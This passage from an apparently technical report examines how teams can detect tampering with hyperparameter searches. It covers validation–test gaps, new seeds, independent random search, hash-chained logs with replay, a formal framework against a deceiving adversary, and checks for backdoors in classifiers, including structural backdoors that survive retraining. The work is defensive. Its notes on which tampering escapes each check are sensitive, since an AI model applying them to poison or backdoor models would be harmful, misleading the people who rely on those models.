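The gap tends to be smaller with more validation data. Agbaria's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*, is based on 480 searches. The gap was 0.2 points on a task with 8,980 validation examples and just under 0.9 points on one with 1,257, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

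Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) provide the closest measurements for image classifiers in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models and measured how much test accuracy a team gains by choosing among 30 random configurations on the test set. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.08 to 0.18 points, smaller than the variation of 0.21 to 0.29 points they found when they repeated the whole procedure with new data splits and seeds. On a small language task the gain reached 2.8 points. They did not test Bayesian optimisation, which might overfit more.

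In the running example, the difference between an untampered score on 5,000 validation photographs and one on 10,000 test photographs has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Choosing the highest validation score also favours lucky results, which can add a few tenths, so a gap of up to one point is unremarkable. An attacker who relabels 50 validation photographs can raise a score by at most one point, so this gap would probably not reveal the tampering. An attacker who steers the search with false low scores doesn't widen the gap at all, because the winner's score is genuine.

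### New seeds and an independent random search

Repeating the five leading configurations three times each takes 15 runs. If scores scatter by 0.002, these runs separate configurations whose true accuracies differ by more than about 0.003. The person doing the check should draw the new seeds, because someone who controls them can pick lucky ones. The starting seed accounted for 16% to 28% of the importance of all the tuned settings in tests by Fregonara and colleagues, depending on the task.

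A separate random search can find good configurations that false scores have pushed out of the leading group, since it doesn't use the earlier scores. New seeds don't help with these configurations. Suppose the attacker has steered the team to a configuration with an accuracy of 0.90, and 5% of the search space is better than that. Twenty random runs then have a 64% chance of finding something better, and 59 runs have a 95% chance. If only 1% of the space is better, 59 runs have a 45% chance. The random search also needs its own measuring path, or the attacker can lower its scores too.

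A search that does worse than random search should be investigated, but the result doesn't prove tampering. In AgentHPOBench, which ran each method five times, TPE did worse than random search although nobody had falsified a score. The comparison can also miss tampering, because if the attacker's target region is as good as any other, random search will find nothing better, however long it runs.

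### Protected logs

A protected log makes later changes to the scores detectable. In one method, each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, a short code that changes if anything in that entry changes. If someone edits an old score, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches. An attacker who controls the whole log could recompute the later hashes, so the team should send the latest hash to someone outside the team after every run.

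The log also has to be complete. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) defines a log as a record of every choice and measurement in a search, with everything needed to reproduce it, including the code, the random seed and the settings of the search method. The team should also record crashed runs and the origin of any imported results.

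With such a log, the team can replay the search in minutes. It gives the recorded scores to the same software with the same seed, then compares the proposed configurations with those in the log. If an attacker changed the score of run 12 during the search, after the software had used it to choose run 13, the proposals will probably differ from run 13 onwards. Neither the hashes nor the replay can detect a score that was already false when it entered the log.

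### An adversary who never forges a score

A team can also reach a false conclusion from genuine scores. Cooper and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with several optimisers, using a grid of learning rates from an earlier paper. Plain gradient descent beat Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. When they also tuned a second Adam hyperparameter, the advantage disappeared. Re-running either search would reproduce its result, so a reproducibility check wouldn't show which conclusion to believe.

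*Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* describes an imaginary demon, after the one in Descartes's *Meditations*. The demon can run any search with any settings and seeds, and can erase logs it doesn't like before showing the rest to the researcher. It can't forge scores or control the random number generator. It represents the worst outcome of choices that researchers usually make by habit or accident.

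Let $p$ be a conclusion such as "gradient descent beats Adam". $\mathcal{B}p$ means that the researcher concludes $p$, and $\Diamond_t$ means that the demon has a strategy that is certain to bring this about in an expected time of at most $t$. A procedure is non-deceptive if

$$\neg\left(\Diamond_t \mathcal{B}p \wedge \Diamond_t \mathcal{B}\neg p\right),$$

so that the demon can't choose which of two opposite conclusions the researcher reaches. A sceptical researcher can always meet this condition by accepting $p$ only if the demon could not have made them accept the opposite. In general, however, this is hard to check.

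For random search, Cooper and colleagues give a practical version. The researcher runs $KR$ random configurations, divides them into $R$ groups of $K$, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. The proof assumes that people broadly agree on where to search, so that no configuration is more than $e^{\gamma}$ times as likely under one permitted sampling distribution as under another. The procedure is then non-deceptive if

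$$R \ge \sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}}.$$

Suppose each training run takes one unit of time, $K$ is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.1. Protecting against a demon with 1,000 runs then requires 17 groups, or 170 runs. If the demon has a hundred times as many runs, protection still requires only 1,650. But if $\gamma$ is 1, protecting against a demon with 1,000 runs requires nearly 15,000 runs, because the demon has much more freedom to choose the ranges.

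Their experiment used a looser rule, which the theorem doesn't cover. They trained 200 networks with each of three optimisers, drew 10,000 small subsamples and took a majority vote in each. About 79% of the votes went against the claim that gradient descent beats Adam. A researcher who required 75% agreement would reject the claim, while one who required 80% would conclude nothing.

This defence doesn't cover forged scores, but it is relevant when an insider chooses the search ranges or imports only the favourable part of an earlier search. Cooper and colleagues recommend explaining how the ranges were chosen and extending them until performance starts to fall. A protected log that includes abandoned searches would also reveal selective deletion.

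Cooper's dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), repeats the framework and its recommendations. Later research has mostly measured overfitting in searches, and no published work seems to extend the logic to false scores. Selective tuning can already mislead readers. Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a single model, deliberately tuned on the test set, reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body.

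### Behaviour that the objective omits

All the checks so far compare scores for the same objective, so they can't detect a network that scores well but misbehaves in some other way. Accuracy by class is easy to add. A fall from 90% to 70% on a rare class, such as the cats in the earlier example, hardly changes the overall score. But the same fall is about seven times the standard error when accuracy is measured on the 110 cat photographs alone.

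To check for backdoors, the team can use the trigger-search tools described earlier, which don't require retraining the classifier. The team can also measure, as *Mithridates* does, how little poisoned data a classifier trained with the chosen configuration needs to learn a trigger. This takes about 27 runs.

Retraining the winning model on trusted data removes most backdoors that came from poisoned data, but not backdoors built into the network's structure. Childress and colleagues cite an experiment in which a structural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after complete retraining on clean photographs, while an ordinary one fell below 2%. Retraining on the original poisoned data would plant a data backdoor again.

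### Recommendations and tested measures

Official guidance mostly concerns files. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries recommended tracking the origin of training data, checking it with hashes and digitally signing any revisions. A month earlier, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, had released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. Both approaches can reveal that a file has changed since someone approved it, but not whether a score was true in the first place. Childress and colleagues list cryptographic attestation, which would provide verifiable evidence of a model's origin, as future work.

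Researchers have tested several ways to reduce overfitting, but only in searches without an attacker. In the data that Schneider and colleagues analysed, five rounds of five-fold cross-validation cut the odds of overtuning by about 38% compared with a single validation set. That requires 25 training runs per configuration instead of one, or 2,500 runs for the search of 100 configurations.

Schröder and colleagues recommend drawing new training and validation splits during the search, or at least before the final evaluation. The evidence for this is mixed. Schneider and colleagues found that using new splits for each configuration cut the odds of overtuning by about 23% in searches that used a single validation set and ROC AUC, but across all the settings they compared, the odds rose slightly. ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks examples.

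Redrawing the validation set for each run could also weaken an attack on a fixed validation set. If the team pools its 50,000 training and validation photographs and draws a new 5,000 for validation each time, only about five of 50 relabelled photographs will be in the validation set in any one run. The other 45 or so will be in the training set, where they make up about 0.1% of the data.
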